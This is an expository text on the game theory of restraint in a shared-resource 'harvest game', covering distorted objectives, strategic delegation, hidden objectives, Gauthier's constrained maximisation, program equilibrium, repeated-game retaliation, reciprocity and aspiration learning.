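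The agent in this example earns more by pursuing something other than its own earnings. A restrained objective is the same kind of commitment, but in the harvest game it commits the agent to taking less, and a greedy rival responds by taking more.

### Why some small distortion almost always pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved a general version of this idea. They consider an agent that maximises its payoff plus a distortion, such as concern for others, spite, overconfidence or a desire for status. A number t sets the degree of the distortion, and the agent is greedy when t = 0. For example, t could be positive for concern for the rival and negative for spite. The rival is greedy and can see the agent's objective, and the two play the Nash equilibrium given their objectives.

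Raising t slightly from zero changes agent i's real payoff at the rate

(∂π_i/∂x_i)(dx_i/dt) + (∂π_i/∂x_j)(dx_j/dt)

The first product is the direct effect, which comes from the change in the agent's own action. It is zero because a greedy agent is already at the top of its payoff curve, where the slope ∂π_i/∂x_i is zero. The second product is the indirect effect, which comes from the rival's response. It is zero only if the rival's action does not change, or if a small change in that action does not affect the agent's payoff.

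Heifetz and colleagues prove that small random changes to the payoffs and the distortion would almost surely eliminate these cases. So in almost every game, a small distortion in one direction raises the agent's payoff, and one in the opposite direction lowers it.

In the harvest game, the rival's response changes an agent's payoff roughly twenty times as much as the agent's own departure from its best reply. If the agent takes 4.1 instead of 4 while its rival stays at 4, its payoff falls from 16 to 15.99. When the rival responds by cutting back to 3.95, the agent's payoff rises to about 16.2. If the agent takes 3.9 instead, the direct loss is again 0.01, but the rival then takes 4.05 and the agent ends up with about 15.8.

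The theorem also holds with more than two agents, but it requires actions that vary continuously and an equilibrium that is not at the edge of the possible range. If agents in the harvest game can take only 3 or 4, an agent facing a greedy rival takes 4 for any weight λ below 1/4, so a slight concern for the rival has no effect. Infinitely repeated games pose another problem because they usually have a great many equilibria, and Heifetz and colleagues note that the effect of a small distortion then depends on which one the agents play.

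### When concern for the rival pays

A designer still needs to know which direction pays. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, give a rule for symmetric games between two agents, under conditions that ensure a single equilibrium. The answer is the product of three signs:

- plus if a higher action by the rival helps the agent, minus if it hurts
- plus if the actions are strategic complements, minus if they are substitutes
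- plus if the distortion raises the agent's own action, minus if it lowers it

The rule is simpler when the distortion is a weight on the rival's payoff. An agent that cares about its rival does more of what helps the rival and less of what hurts it, so the first and third signs always match and cancel out. Whether the agents help or harm each other, concern for the rival therefore raises an agent's own payoff when actions are strategic complements, and spite raises it when they are substitutes.

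The harvest game is one of strategic substitutes, meaning that when one agent takes more, the other does best by taking less. An agent that puts a weight of λ = 0.5 on its greedy rival's payoff takes 2.4, the rival takes 4.8, and the agent earns 11.52. With λ = −0.5, the agent takes 5.14, the rival takes 3.43, and the agent earns 17.63. Changing the weight from 0.5 to −0.5 raises the agent's payoff but lowers the pair's combined payoff from 34.56 to 29.39.

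Price competition usually works the other way. Suppose two sellers with no costs set prices p_i and p_j, and seller i sells 12 − 2p_i + p_j units. Its profit is

p_i(12 − 2p_i + p_j)

and its best reply is p_i = (12 + p_j)/4. Two greedy sellers charge 4 each and earn 32 each. They would earn 36 each if both charged 6. What the sellers share here is a pool of customers, and a seller holds back by charging more than its best reply, which leaves more of the customers to its rival. For each 1 that it adds to its price, a greedy rival adds 0.25, so the rival follows part of the way instead of undoing the restraint.

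Against a greedy rival, a seller earns the most by putting a weight (λ) of about 0.26 on the rival's profit. It then charges 4.29 and earns 32.14, while the rival charges 4.07 and earns 33.15. The seller gains less than half of one per cent over the 32 it would earn by being greedy too, and the rival gains more. If λ is above about 0.52, the seller earns less than it would by being greedy, and at λ = 1 it earns only 30.86.

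One agent can profit by holding back against a greedy rival, even in a single round and without threats or rewards. In the example, though, the profit is small and depends on choosing the amount of restraint carefully. In the harvest game, even a little concern for the rival costs the agent money.

### When both owners choose an objective

In these calculations, only one agent can depart from greed. Suppose instead that each agent has an owner who chooses its weight λ to maximise the agent's real payoff, and that everyone can see the chosen weights.

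In the harvest game, a rival with a weight of −1/3 takes 6 − x_i/3. It gives up only a third of a unit for each extra unit the agent takes, whereas a greedy rival would give up half. Against this rival the agent earns

x_i(6 − 2x_i/3)

which peaks at x_i = 4.5. A weight of −1/3 makes 4.5 the agent's own choice when its rival takes 4.5. If both owners choose −1/3, neither can gain by changing, and each earns 13.5 instead of the 16 that plain greed would bring. Each owner chooses spite to make the other agent back down, but when both choose it they end up taking 9 units between them instead of 8.

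Heifetz and colleagues study a family of games that includes both examples. An agent's payoff is x_i(α − bx_j − x_i), where b measures how strongly the rival's action hurts it, and the weights settle at

λ = −b/(2 + b)

They prove that a population of agents converges to this weight from any starting mixture when b is between −1/2 and 2/5 but not zero. The harvest game has b = 1, outside this range, so the formula gives only one of several possible outcomes, the only one in which the owners choose equal weights. In another, one owner chooses −1 and the other chooses 0, and their agents earn 18 and 9. In every such outcome the agents take 9 units in total and together earn 27, less than the 32 that two greedy agents earn. An owner who can choose first and stick to the choice may still gain individually.

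The pricing game has b = −1/2, at the edge of the range, and a direct calculation confirms that both owners choose a weight of +1/3. Both sellers then charge 4.5 and earn 33.75. The owners are as self-interested as in the harvest game, and each still tries to influence the other's agent, but here their choices recover almost half of the profit that greedy sellers lose.

### Hiring a manager with a different goal

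A firm's owner can give it a goal other than pure profit by hiring a manager and rewarding them for something other than profit alone. Economists call this strategic delegation, an idea developed in the 1980s by John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Steven Sklivas. *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1999) summarises the finding of Vickers and of Fershtman and Judd that, in simple models where firms choose quantities, a firm that gives some weight to its sales or its relative profit earns more profit than rivals that pursue profit alone.

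Suppose the agents in the harvest game are sellers, and one firm's owner pays the manager a bonus of 3 per unit sold, recovering the cost through a lower salary. The manager then behaves as if the first unit were worth 15 instead of 12, and sells 6 units. A greedy rival sells 3, and the manager's firm earns 18.

If both owners use bonuses, each settles on a bonus of 2.4 per unit sold. Each firm then sells 4.8 units and earns 11.52, even less than the 13.5 each earns with spiteful weights. A manager with a bonus still cuts sales by half a unit for each extra unit the rival sells, whereas a spiteful manager cuts them by only a third. Each owner therefore gains more from making its own manager sell aggressively when the rival's manager works for a bonus, so both owners encourage more aggressive selling. The owners' profits depend on the kinds of contract they can write as well as on the market.

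Heifetz and colleagues observe that their theorem extends the case for delegation well beyond these models. In almost every game with continuous actions, an owner can gain by hiring someone whose preferences differ from the owner's, provided rivals can see the difference. But owners don't necessarily gain when all of them do this, as the harvest game shows.

Koçkesen and colleagues prove that, in several broad classes of symmetric games, an agent that cares about its relative as well as its absolute payoff earns more than greedy agents in the same game. These classes include games of shared resources, quantity competition and price competition. Hehenkamp's *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games* extends the result to some games in which actions are neither substitutes nor complements throughout.

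A spiteful agent also out-earns a greedy rival in price competition, even though concern for the rival is what raises an agent's own profit there. It still earns less than it would have earned by being greedy. In the pricing game, a seller with a weight of −0.5 on its rival's profit charges 3.48 and earns 31.02, while its greedy rival charges 3.87 and earns 29.97. The spiteful seller could have earned 32 by being greedy. An owner who wants income should choose a different manager, unless firms survive by earning more than their rivals.

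When two agents' actions are strategic complements, a spiteful agent cannot earn less than a greedy one in equilibrium. Suppose it did, with the greedy agent choosing a and the spiteful one choosing b. The greedy agent does at least as well with a as with b against a rival that chooses b. Because the actions are complements, a has an even greater advantage over b against a rival that chooses a. The spiteful agent could therefore raise its own payoff and close the gap by copying its rival, so the original choices could not have been an equilibrium.

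Koçkesen and colleagues add that a firm may gain this advantage by accident. If owners cannot observe their managers' effort and the whole industry has good and bad years, it can make sense to pay managers partly for how well their firm does relative to others. This filters out the luck that all firms share, but it also makes each manager a tougher competitor.

### Hidden objectives

An agent gains from a distorted objective only through its rival's response, so the advantage disappears if the rival does not know about the objective. In the harvest game, if the rival expects greed and takes 4, an agent that takes 6 earns 12 instead of 18. No amount it could take would earn more than the 16 it gets by acting greedily.

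In the harvest game, a restrained agent earns more if its rival doesn't know about its restraint. If it takes 3 and the rival stays at 4, it earns 15, compared with 13.5 when the rival knows and responds. The group also earns more, 35 instead of 33.75. In the pricing game, secrecy hurts the restrained seller. If it charges 4.29 while its rival stays at 4, it earns 31.84, which turns the small gain from restraint into a small loss.

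An objective that is visible but easy to change has much the same weakness as a hidden one. Suppose an owner announces an agent that always takes 6. Once the rival has settled on 3, the owner would gain by secretly making the agent greedy, since it would then take 4.5 and earn 20.25. If the rival expects this, the announcement achieves nothing. The pricing game has the same problem. After its rival has set a price of 4.07, the seller with a weight of 0.26 could earn 32.29 instead of 32.14 by becoming greedy. Michael Katz's 1991 paper, *Game-Playing Agents: Unobservable Contracts as Precommitments*, examines delegation under secret contracts.

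Several theorists, including Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya in 2007, have shown that greedy objectives are stable under evolution when nobody can observe anyone's objective. Heifetz and colleagues accept this result but argue that complete secrecy is an extreme case. Agents that cannot see each other's objectives may still reach the same equilibrium as if they could, by repeatedly adjusting to each other's actions. In the harvest game, a rival will increase its take once it notices that a restrained agent is taking less. A secret objective therefore protects a restrained agent only while its behaviour is also hidden or its rival is slow to respond.

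Heifetz and colleagues study intermediate cases using agents that overestimate the value of each unit they take. Such an agent behaves exactly like the manager with a bonus. In one version, each agent sees the other's bias with a random error that never exceeds a fixed size. Heifetz and colleagues prove that a population of these agents does not converge to unbiased greed. The limit on the error matters because it allows agents to tell a large enough bias from none. The result covers only this example. Heifetz and colleagues could not extend their general theorem to games with hidden information, because such games usually have many equilibria.

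Their companion paper considers agents that see each other's bias perfectly in some encounters and not at all in the rest. If the bias stays hidden in a share ρ of encounters, the harvest game has a balance at an overestimate of

24(1 − ρ)/(10 − ρ)

per unit. This is 2.4 when agents always see each other's bias, about 1.26 when they see it half the time, and about 0.26 when they see it one time in ten. The bias shrinks as secrecy grows but disappears only when secrecy is complete. The formula is the same if the agent instead has the resource to itself a share ρ of the time, since a bias with no rival to influence is also pure cost. In the harvest game this bias leads agents to take more. In the pricing game it leads sellers to charge more, so there even occasional visibility favours some restraint.

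Agents may also try to display an objective that they do not have. If they can do so without reducing their payoff, rivals have no reason to believe the display, and the agents go back to playing as greedy ones would. Heifetz and colleagues therefore assume that an agent's payoff falls by c times the square of the gap between its real and displayed bias. With c = 1, agents in the harvest game settle on a real overestimate of 1.96 and display one of 2.45. They are less aggressive than they would be if rivals could see their objectives directly, but they appear slightly more aggressive. The two figures meet at 2.4 only when c is large enough to rule out deception.

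In *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, Pardo (2017) reports that Dekel and his co-authors found that even a rare signal can destabilise an equilibrium of greedy play if it fully reveals the opponent's objective. Pardo shows that a nearly uninformative signal cannot do this however often agents receive it, at least when each agent's equilibrium action is strictly better for it than any alternative. A designer who relies on visible restraint would therefore do better to let rivals inspect the objective fully but occasionally than to give them frequent, vague hints.

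## Restraint on condition that others hold back

An agent that always takes 3 earns only 13.5 against a greedy rival, because the rival can safely take 4.5. An agent might avoid this loss through conditional restraint, holding back only toward agents that hold back too. It then has to tell which agents those are. It can try to judge its rival's disposition before either takes anything, or watch what the rival takes and retaliate in later rounds.

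### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier worked out the first approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that a self-interested agent has reason to keep an agreement even when breaking it would pay better, as in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser, which is a greedy agent, always makes its best reply. A constrained maximiser does its part in a joint plan if it expects the others to do theirs. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, explains that when agents can't communicate, the plan is the one they would have agreed on if they could have bargained rationally and bound themselves to the result. For two identical agents in the harvest game, that plan is 3 each.

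A constrained maximiser acts greedily against a rival it believes to be greedy. Otherwise, in Gauthier's words as quoted in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021), it would "play into their hands". If all agents could see each other's dispositions perfectly, two constrained maximisers would each take 3 and earn 18, while agents in any pair that included a greedy one would each take 4 and earn 16. A greedy agent could never take 4.5 while its rival took 3. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, attributes the constrained maximiser's advantage to the opportunities its disposition brings, since others let it into arrangements from which they would exclude a greedy agent.

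### How well agents must read each other

Gauthier did not assume perfect sight. He called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. To work out how much translucency his argument needs, he scaled the payoffs so that an agent gets 1 when it exploits a restrained rival and 0 when a rival exploits it. Mutual restraint pays u″ and mutual greed pays u′, with u″ larger than u′. There are three further quantities:

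- r is the share of the population that is constrained.
- p is the probability that two constrained agents recognise each other and both hold back.
- q is the probability that a constrained agent fails to recognise a greedy one, which does recognise it and exploits it.

Every agent gets u′ unless it cooperates, exploits someone or falls victim to exploitation. A constrained agent therefore expects

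u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

and a greedy agent expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The constrained agent does better when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right compares what a greedy agent gains by exploiting someone with what a constrained agent gains by cooperating. The second term covers the constrained agent's losses to exploiters, which matter more when greedy agents far outnumber constrained ones.

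In the harvest game, exploiting a restrained rival earns 20.25, mutual restraint 18, mutual greed 16 and being exploited 13.5. On Gauthier's scale, u″ is about 0.67 and u′ about 0.37, and the condition becomes

p/q > 2.125 + 1.25(1 − r)/r

Mutual recognition must be about 3.4 times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and 13.4 times as likely if only one agent in ten is. Even when almost everyone is constrained, the ratio must exceed 2.1, because a greedy agent that goes undetected gains 4.25 while a cooperating agent gains only 2.

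The condition also implies that conditional restraint is hard to get started. If agents read each other well enough that p/q is 5, constrained agents earn more than greedy agents only once they make up about 30% of the population. Sugden therefore reads Gauthier as showing that constrained maximisation is better when dispositions are translucent enough, not that it is better unconditionally.

Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, in which one constrained agent recognises another but is itself mistaken for a greedy agent. In the harvest game this mistake does little damage on average. One agent takes 3 and the other 4, and together they still earn more than two greedy agents would. Franssen's main criticism is that Gauthier's argument works only for a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone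 chooses a disposition at once, nobody can treat r as given, and an agent that expects the others to choose greed does best to choose it too.

People may act as if they were translucent even when they are not choosing a disposition for life. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) models players who believe that if they switch to defecting, the other player may notice and change course. This assumption reproduces many of the patterns seen in experiments on prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In the version of the harvest game where agents can take only 3 or 4, an agent that expects its rival to take 3 will also take 3 if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the rival would detect a switch to 4 and match it.

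### Parfit's objection

Gauthier held that the disposition is profitable and also that, if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. On his view, a constrained maximiser therefore acts rationally when it takes 3 even though it could take 4.5. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it may be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

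In his main example, two people share a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One becomes someone who always carries out threats, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The victim's best defence is to become someone who always ignores threats, since threatening such a person is pointless. But the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the victim to refuse and die.

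Gauthier at first accepted this. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only while one has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit replies by supposing that the disposition had once saved the victim's life. It has then done more good than harm overall, so on the revised view the victim should still die for a coconut. Gauthier could revise his view again to require that the disposition be in the agent's interests at the time of acting. This would resolve the coconut case but weaken the defence of promise-keeping, because someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly would do better to lose their trustworthiness just long enough to do it.

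MacIntosh (2022) describes a different retreat. Gauthier's 1984 theory held that it was rational to carry out both assurances and threats, while his 1994 theory covered only assurances.

Parfit also points out that an agent would do better still by appearing trustworthy while remaining greedy. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to keep this up. He later gave up that claim and suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh what one loses by keeping promises one could have broken. Parfit asks what those benefits are for someone who can deceive successfully, and thinks the argument still needs the assumption that people are translucent. The inequality supports him, because a greedy agent that passes for a constrained one raises q.

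Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view of rationality will be better off than people who accept the standard one. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that this argument relies on the standard view to support Gauthier's own. If the standard view is true, Gauthier's must be false, since the two are incompatible. If the standard view is false, an argument that relies on it can't support Gauthier's.

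This seems to me a strong case against Gauthier's account of rational action, but it leaves much of his practical advice intact.

Parfit agrees that a self-interested agent should acquire the disposition if that would be best for it. He and Gauthier disagree only about whether the agent's later acts are rational.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, considers two accounts of such a disposition. It might be a permanent mechanism that forces the agent to cooperate with its own kind whatever it would prefer at the time. The agent's behaviour is then constrained, but hard to call voluntary or rational. Alternatively, the agent might come to prefer cooperating with agents that share this preference. Cooperation is then rational in the ordinary sense, but the agent is no longer constrained. MacIntosh thinks the second account fits Gauthier's argument better.

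A designer can use either the mechanism or the preference. The mechanism resembles a cap and the preference resembles a weight on the rival's payoff, but each applies only toward agents of the same kind. MacIntosh raises a timing problem for both designs. Once the rival has irrevocably taken 3, the disposition has served its purpose, and an agent that can shed it gains 2.25 by shedding it. Conditional restraint therefore has to be hard to remove as well as hard to fake.

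### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can come closer than people to meeting these requirements, because one program can inspect another's code. The philosopher Peter Danielson explored this in his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*, where he wrote dispositions like Gauthier's as short programs and matched them against each other.

Danielson distinguished conditional cooperators from what he called reciprocal cooperators. A conditional cooperator cooperates with any agent that cooperates with it, including one that cooperates with everybody. A reciprocal cooperator holds back only when it must do so to make the other agent hold back, so it exploits unconditional cooperators. In the harvest game, against an agent that always takes 3, a conditional cooperator earns 18 and a reciprocal cooperator earns 20.25. Readable code protects conditional agents from greedy ones, but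 it also makes unconditional cooperators easier to find and exploit.

If each program decides what to do by running the other, neither ever finishes. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this in his 2004 paper on "program equilibrium" by having programs compare code instead of running it. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. In the harvest game, the program could take 3 if the rival's code is identical to its own and 4 otherwise. If both owners submit this program, each earns 18. If one owner submits a different program, the rival takes 4 and that owner earns at most 16, so neither gains by switching, even though the agents harvest only once.

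This arrangement avoids Parfit's objection because each owner maximises by choosing the best program, which then carries out its instructions. Nobody has to defend an act against their own interests. But it works only if the code a rival reads is the code that will run. An owner who can display one program and run another can again seem trustworthy while remaining greedy.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself, including some very unequal ones. In the harvest game an agent cannot guarantee itself more than zero, because its rival can take all 12 units and make the resource worthless. Two programs could therefore sustain harvests of 5 and 1, with payoffs of 30 and 6, if each is written to ruin the resource when the other's code is different.

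A test for identical code is also fragile, because two programs that behave identically will fail it if one contains an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust approach in 2019. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating its rival. Otherwise it simulates what the rival would do against it and copies the result. If the rival uses the same rule, the chain of simulations ends when one program cooperates without running another simulation, and every program further up the chain copies that choice. Two such programs therefore always take 3, even if different people wrote them in different styles.

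In the version of the harvest game with only 3 and 4, no rival program can gain by failing to hold back as long as ε is at most 1/3. For example, if ε is 0.1, a program that always takes 4 earns 16.4 on average, compared with the 18 it would get by holding back. A smaller ε makes exploitation less profitable but requires more computation. Two of Oesterheld's programs need an average of 1/ε runs to reach a decision, or ten runs when ε is 0.1.

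### Retaliation over repeated rounds

Agents that share a resource for a long time can react to each other's harvests without knowing anything about each other's code. Suppose the harvest game repeats indefinitely and both agents follow a grim trigger, the rule "take 3 until someone takes more, then be greedy forever". As in the fishery models, a payoff one round later counts δ times as much as a payoff now.

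An agent that keeps to the rule earns 18 in every round, which is worth 18/(1 − δ) in total. If it breaks the rule, its best harvest is 4.5. It earns 20.25 in that round and 16 in every later one, which is worth 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

δ ≥ (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16) = 0.53

With n agents, each takes 6/n under the rule. An agent that breaks it does best to take 3(n + 1)/n, and the same calculation gives

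δ ≥ (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1)

| Agents | Each earns by holding back | One earns by breaking the rule | Each earns afterwards | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 20.25 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 12.96 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 10.89 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 9.18 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Agents need more patience in larger groups because breaking the rule is more tempting. Breaking it raises the offender's payoff for that round by an eighth in a group of two, but triples it in a group of ten, because the nine others have left the resource in good condition. The greed that follows also lowers payoffs more in a larger group, but this only partly offsets the temptation.

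The threat in this rule is easier to believe than the bomber's. After someone takes too much, each agent expects the others to take the greedy amount, and its own best reply is to do the same, so retaliating requires no sacrifice. But all of them would gain by forgiving the offence and starting again, and an agent that expects forgiveness has little reason to hold back in the first place.

### Noise, hidden harvests and a known last round

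The grim trigger assumes that agents see each other's harvests accurately and at once. If they notice a breach only after k rounds, the offender gets the higher payoff for that long, and δ^k, rather than δ, has to reach the levels in the table. A delay of two rounds raises the minimum δ from 0.53 to 0.73 for two agents, and from 0.75 to 0.87 for ten.

Some breaches may go unnoticed. With δ = 0.9, two agents can sustain restraint if they detect each breach with probability at least 1/8. Ten agents need a probability of about 1/3, and they also have more harvests to watch.

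False alarms can also end restraint. Agents who can see only what a unit is worth can't tell a bad season from an overharvest. Suppose two agents with δ = 0.9 have a 5% chance in each round of wrongly concluding that someone took too much. Under the grim trigger, their restraint lasts 20 rounds on average and then ends for good. They earn a discounted average of about 17.4 per round, which preserves roughly 70% of the gain from restraint over greed.

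Agents can lose less by retaliating with ordinary greed for a limited number of rounds, but the penalty still has to outweigh the gain from a breach. For two agents, one round is never enough, because the offender gains 2.25 and then loses only 2. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.67. Ten agents need at least four rounds, and at δ = 0.9 four are just enough.

An agent that copies its rival's last harvest forgives sooner, but a single mistake can set off repeated retaliation. If one of two such agents takes 4 by accident, they then alternate, with one taking 4 while the other takes 3, until another mistake occurs. Rules that overlook an occasional lapse can break the cycle.

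If greedy agents know which round is the last, and know that the others are greedy too, the threat of retaliation cannot sustain restraint. Nothing they do in the last round can affect later payoffs, so both take 4. Holding back in the round before therefore protects nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Restraint can survive if the end is uncertain. For example, an agent that values future payoffs fully but sees a 30% chance that each round is the last has an effective δ of 0.7, which is enough for restraint among two or five agents but not among ten.

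McClennen notes that a greedy agent and a constrained maximiser may both retaliate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only the constrained maximiser will cooperate in a round known to be the last, if it expects its rival to be constrained too.

### Many stable outcomes

Agents patient enough to sustain full restraint may still not reach it. Taking 4 in every round is also an equilibrium, because no agent gains by holding back alone. Many degrees of partial restraint lie between these two extremes.

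This helps impatient agents. If two agents both take x in each round and punish any breach with permanent greed, the lowest harvest they can sustain, when δ is below 0.53, is

x = (36 − 20δ)/(9 − δ)

With δ = 0.4, they can hold their harvests to 3.26 and earn 17.9 each, almost as much as at the joint optimum. With δ = 0.2, they can still hold them to 3.64 and earn 17.2. The thresholds in the table therefore apply only to full restraint, and agents that fall short of them can often get much of the benefit from partial restraint.

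Unequal agreements can be stable too. Suppose one agent takes 3.3 and the other 2.7 in every round. They earn 19.8 and 16.2. The second agent is barely better off than under mutual greed, but it will still keep to the agreement if its δ is at least 0.93. In the theory of repeated games, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any division that leaves each of them better off than greed would, but the theory doesn't determine which division they will choose. Agents that pursue different agreements may each think the other is cheating and retaliate.

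### Patience without retaliation

Patience can also lead to restraint without any threat of punishment, if overuse damages the resource. *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem* (Joosten, 2011) studies two agents who each choose a fishing technology at the start and cannot change it afterwards, so neither can punish the other. One technology lets the stock recover fully, while the other brings larger catches at first but depletes the stock.

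In his main example, with the stock at full strength, two restrained agents catch 4 each per period and two unrestrained agents catch 5.5 each. If only one is restrained, it catches 3.5 and the other catches 6. Over time, the stock falls to half its full level if one agent is unrestrained and to nothing if both are. If only one agent is unrestrained, its catch therefore falls from 6 to 3, less than the 4 it could have kept catching each period under mutual restraint. Its rival's catch falls from 3.5 to 1.75.

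How the agents weigh early catches against later ones determines which game they are playing. Joosten finds four ranges of patience:

- Very impatient agents choose the harmful technology and, by their own reckoning, are better off than if both had held back.
- Impatient agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Both choose the harmful technology, though both would prefer mutual restraint.
- Moderately patient agents prefer to deplete the stock if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other does not. In each of the two equilibria without random choice, one of them is restrained and the other is not.
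- Patient agents hold back whatever the other does, and the stock stays at its maximum.

Patience alone did not prevent overfishing in Levhari and Mirman's fishery. Joosten's agents do better because they commit at the start, as do the agents in Amir and Nannerup's version with fixed catches. His result depends on fishers having only two kinds of equipment to choose from and being unable to replace their equipment for a long time.

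When the agents differ in patience, the more patient one usually loses out. In five of the six possible pairings of agents from different ranges of patience, the more patient agent holds back and gets its second-worst outcome, while the less patient one depletes the stock and gets its best. In the sixth, between an impatient agent and a very impatient one, neither holds back. Joosten suggests a possible real case off Newfoundland, where, after the Spanish broke an earlier agreement, Canada made a new deal with Spain that gave Canadian fishers smaller quotas.

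Agents need less patience to hold back when the stock is more fragile, because overfishing then reduces it sooner or more severely and they feel the consequences earlier. When Joosten raises the lowest level the stock can reach from zero to a tenth of its maximum, they need more patience.

Joosten cites estimates that fishers discount the future by 25% to 40% a year, or a δ of 0.71 to 0.80. In his example, fishers this impatient would face a prisoner's dilemma. But in the repeated harvest game, if each round lasts a year, the grim trigger could sustain full restraint among up to 7 agents at the lower δ and up to 13 at the higher. The comparison is rough because the harvest game has no stock to deplete, but it suggests that the ability to retaliate can make up for considerable impatience.

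### A taste for reciprocity

In these models, agents hold back because it serves their long-run earnings. People may also simply dislike doing much better or worse than others. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, show how such a dislike changes a shared-resource game that the players face only once. For two agents, the objective they use is

π_i − α max(π_j − π_i, 0) − β max(π_i − π_j, 0)

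Here α measures how much agent i dislikes earning less than its rival, and β how much it dislikes earning more. They assume that β is between 0 and 1 and no larger than α.

When its rival takes less, an agent with this objective may match it instead of taking more, because taking more would put it uncomfortably far ahead. If both agents have the same α and β, any equal harvest between

12(1 − β)/(3 − 2β) and 12(1 + α)/(3 + 2α)

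is an equilibrium. With β = 0.5 and α = 1, the range runs from 3 to 4.8. The two agents can sustain the joint optimum, but they can also get stuck at 4.8, where each earns 11.5 instead of the 16 that greed would bring. An agent that expects its rival to overharvest would rather lose money than fall behind. Falk and his co-authors conclude that reciprocity turns the commons into a coordination game, in which what each agent does depends on what it expects of the others.

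A single greedy agent can prevent this restraint. If agents differ, the lower end of the range depends on the smallest β in the group and the upper end on the smallest α. Both are zero for a greedy agent, so the only equilibrium with equal harvests is the greedy one. Falk and colleagues find that unequal equilibria with less overuse are possible, but only if more than half the group is non-selfish. Those agents' dislike of being ahead must also be strong relative to their dislike of being behind, which Falk and colleagues doubt is common. If a quarter of people are purely selfish, only about one in ten groups of eight would contain no selfish member.

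These predictions fit experiments by Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, in which eight people drew on a common resource. The payoffs had the same form as in the harvest game, but a unit became worthless at a total of 72 instead of 12. Greedy players would take 64 in total, and the joint optimum was 36. In the final period, when players had no future rounds to protect, the average total in six sets of results ranged from 60 to 78. Even eight players with a β of 0.6 could not have brought the total below about 55, and reaching 36 would have required every player to have a β of at least 0.875.

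When players could pay to fine each other, they fined mainly those who took the most, and harvests fell somewhat. In the model, this happens because players who dislike being behind will pay to reduce the earnings of someone who is ahead, and greedy players then have a reason to take less. But the fines were expensive enough that, after subtracting their cost, groups did about as well as groups that could not fine anyone.

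Groups that could not communicate achieved 21% of the possible net gain from the resource, compared with 55% for groups that could talk once and 73% for groups that could talk repeatedly. Promises should make no difference to greedy players, since nobody could enforce them. But players who want to match each other can use a conversation to settle what harvest to expect from everyone. Falk and his co-authors built their model to explain findings like these, so its fit with them is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would have been.

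## Agents that settle for enough and adjust their target

A satisficer's fixed target may be too high for any harvest to reach, or so low that the agent settles for a wasteful harvest. An agent can instead learn its target from its own payoffs, without knowing what the others earn or do. Two such agents often learn to hold back together, although neither sets out to. An agent that faces a greedy rival usually learns to be greedy too.

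### The learning rule

After each round, the agent compares its payoff π with its aspiration level A and does the following:

1. If π is at least A, it repeats its action.
2. If π is below A, it may switch. In Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, the probability of switching depends on the size of the shortfall. In Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, the agent picks at random from all its actions, including the one it has just used.
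3. Either way, it moves its aspiration toward the payoff, to hA + (1 − h)π.

Here h is the share of the old aspiration that the agent keeps, so an h close to 1 means slow adjustment.

Take the prisoner's dilemma version of the harvest game, in which agents can take only 3 or 4. Suppose that both start by taking 4, with an aspiration of 17 and h = 0.9, and that a disappointed agent tosses a coin between 3 and 4. They might then play as follows:

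| Round | Aspirations | Harvests | Payoffs | Who is disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 and 17 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | Both |
| 2 | 16.9 and 16.9 | 3 and 4 | 15 and 20 | The first |
| 3 | 16.71 and 17.21 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | Both |
| 4 | 16.64 and 17.09 | 3 and 3 | 18 and 18 | Neither |
| 5 | 16.78 and 17.18 | 3 and 3 | 18 and 18 | Neither |

While both aspirations are between 16 and 18, mutual greed disappoints both agents. If only one takes 4, it gets 20 and is satisfied, but the other gets 15, is disappointed, and soon takes 4 as well, which disappoints both again. Only mutual restraint satisfies both. Once they reach it, their aspirations rise toward 18 but never pass it, so neither has a reason to change.

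If aspirations hardly move, two agents that start from mutual greed take eight rounds on average to find mutual restraint. They earn an average of 16.75 each while they search. This is between 16 and 18, the range of aspirations that only mutual restraint satisfies, so aspirations that adjust slowly tend to stay there.

### Starting points, speed and shocks

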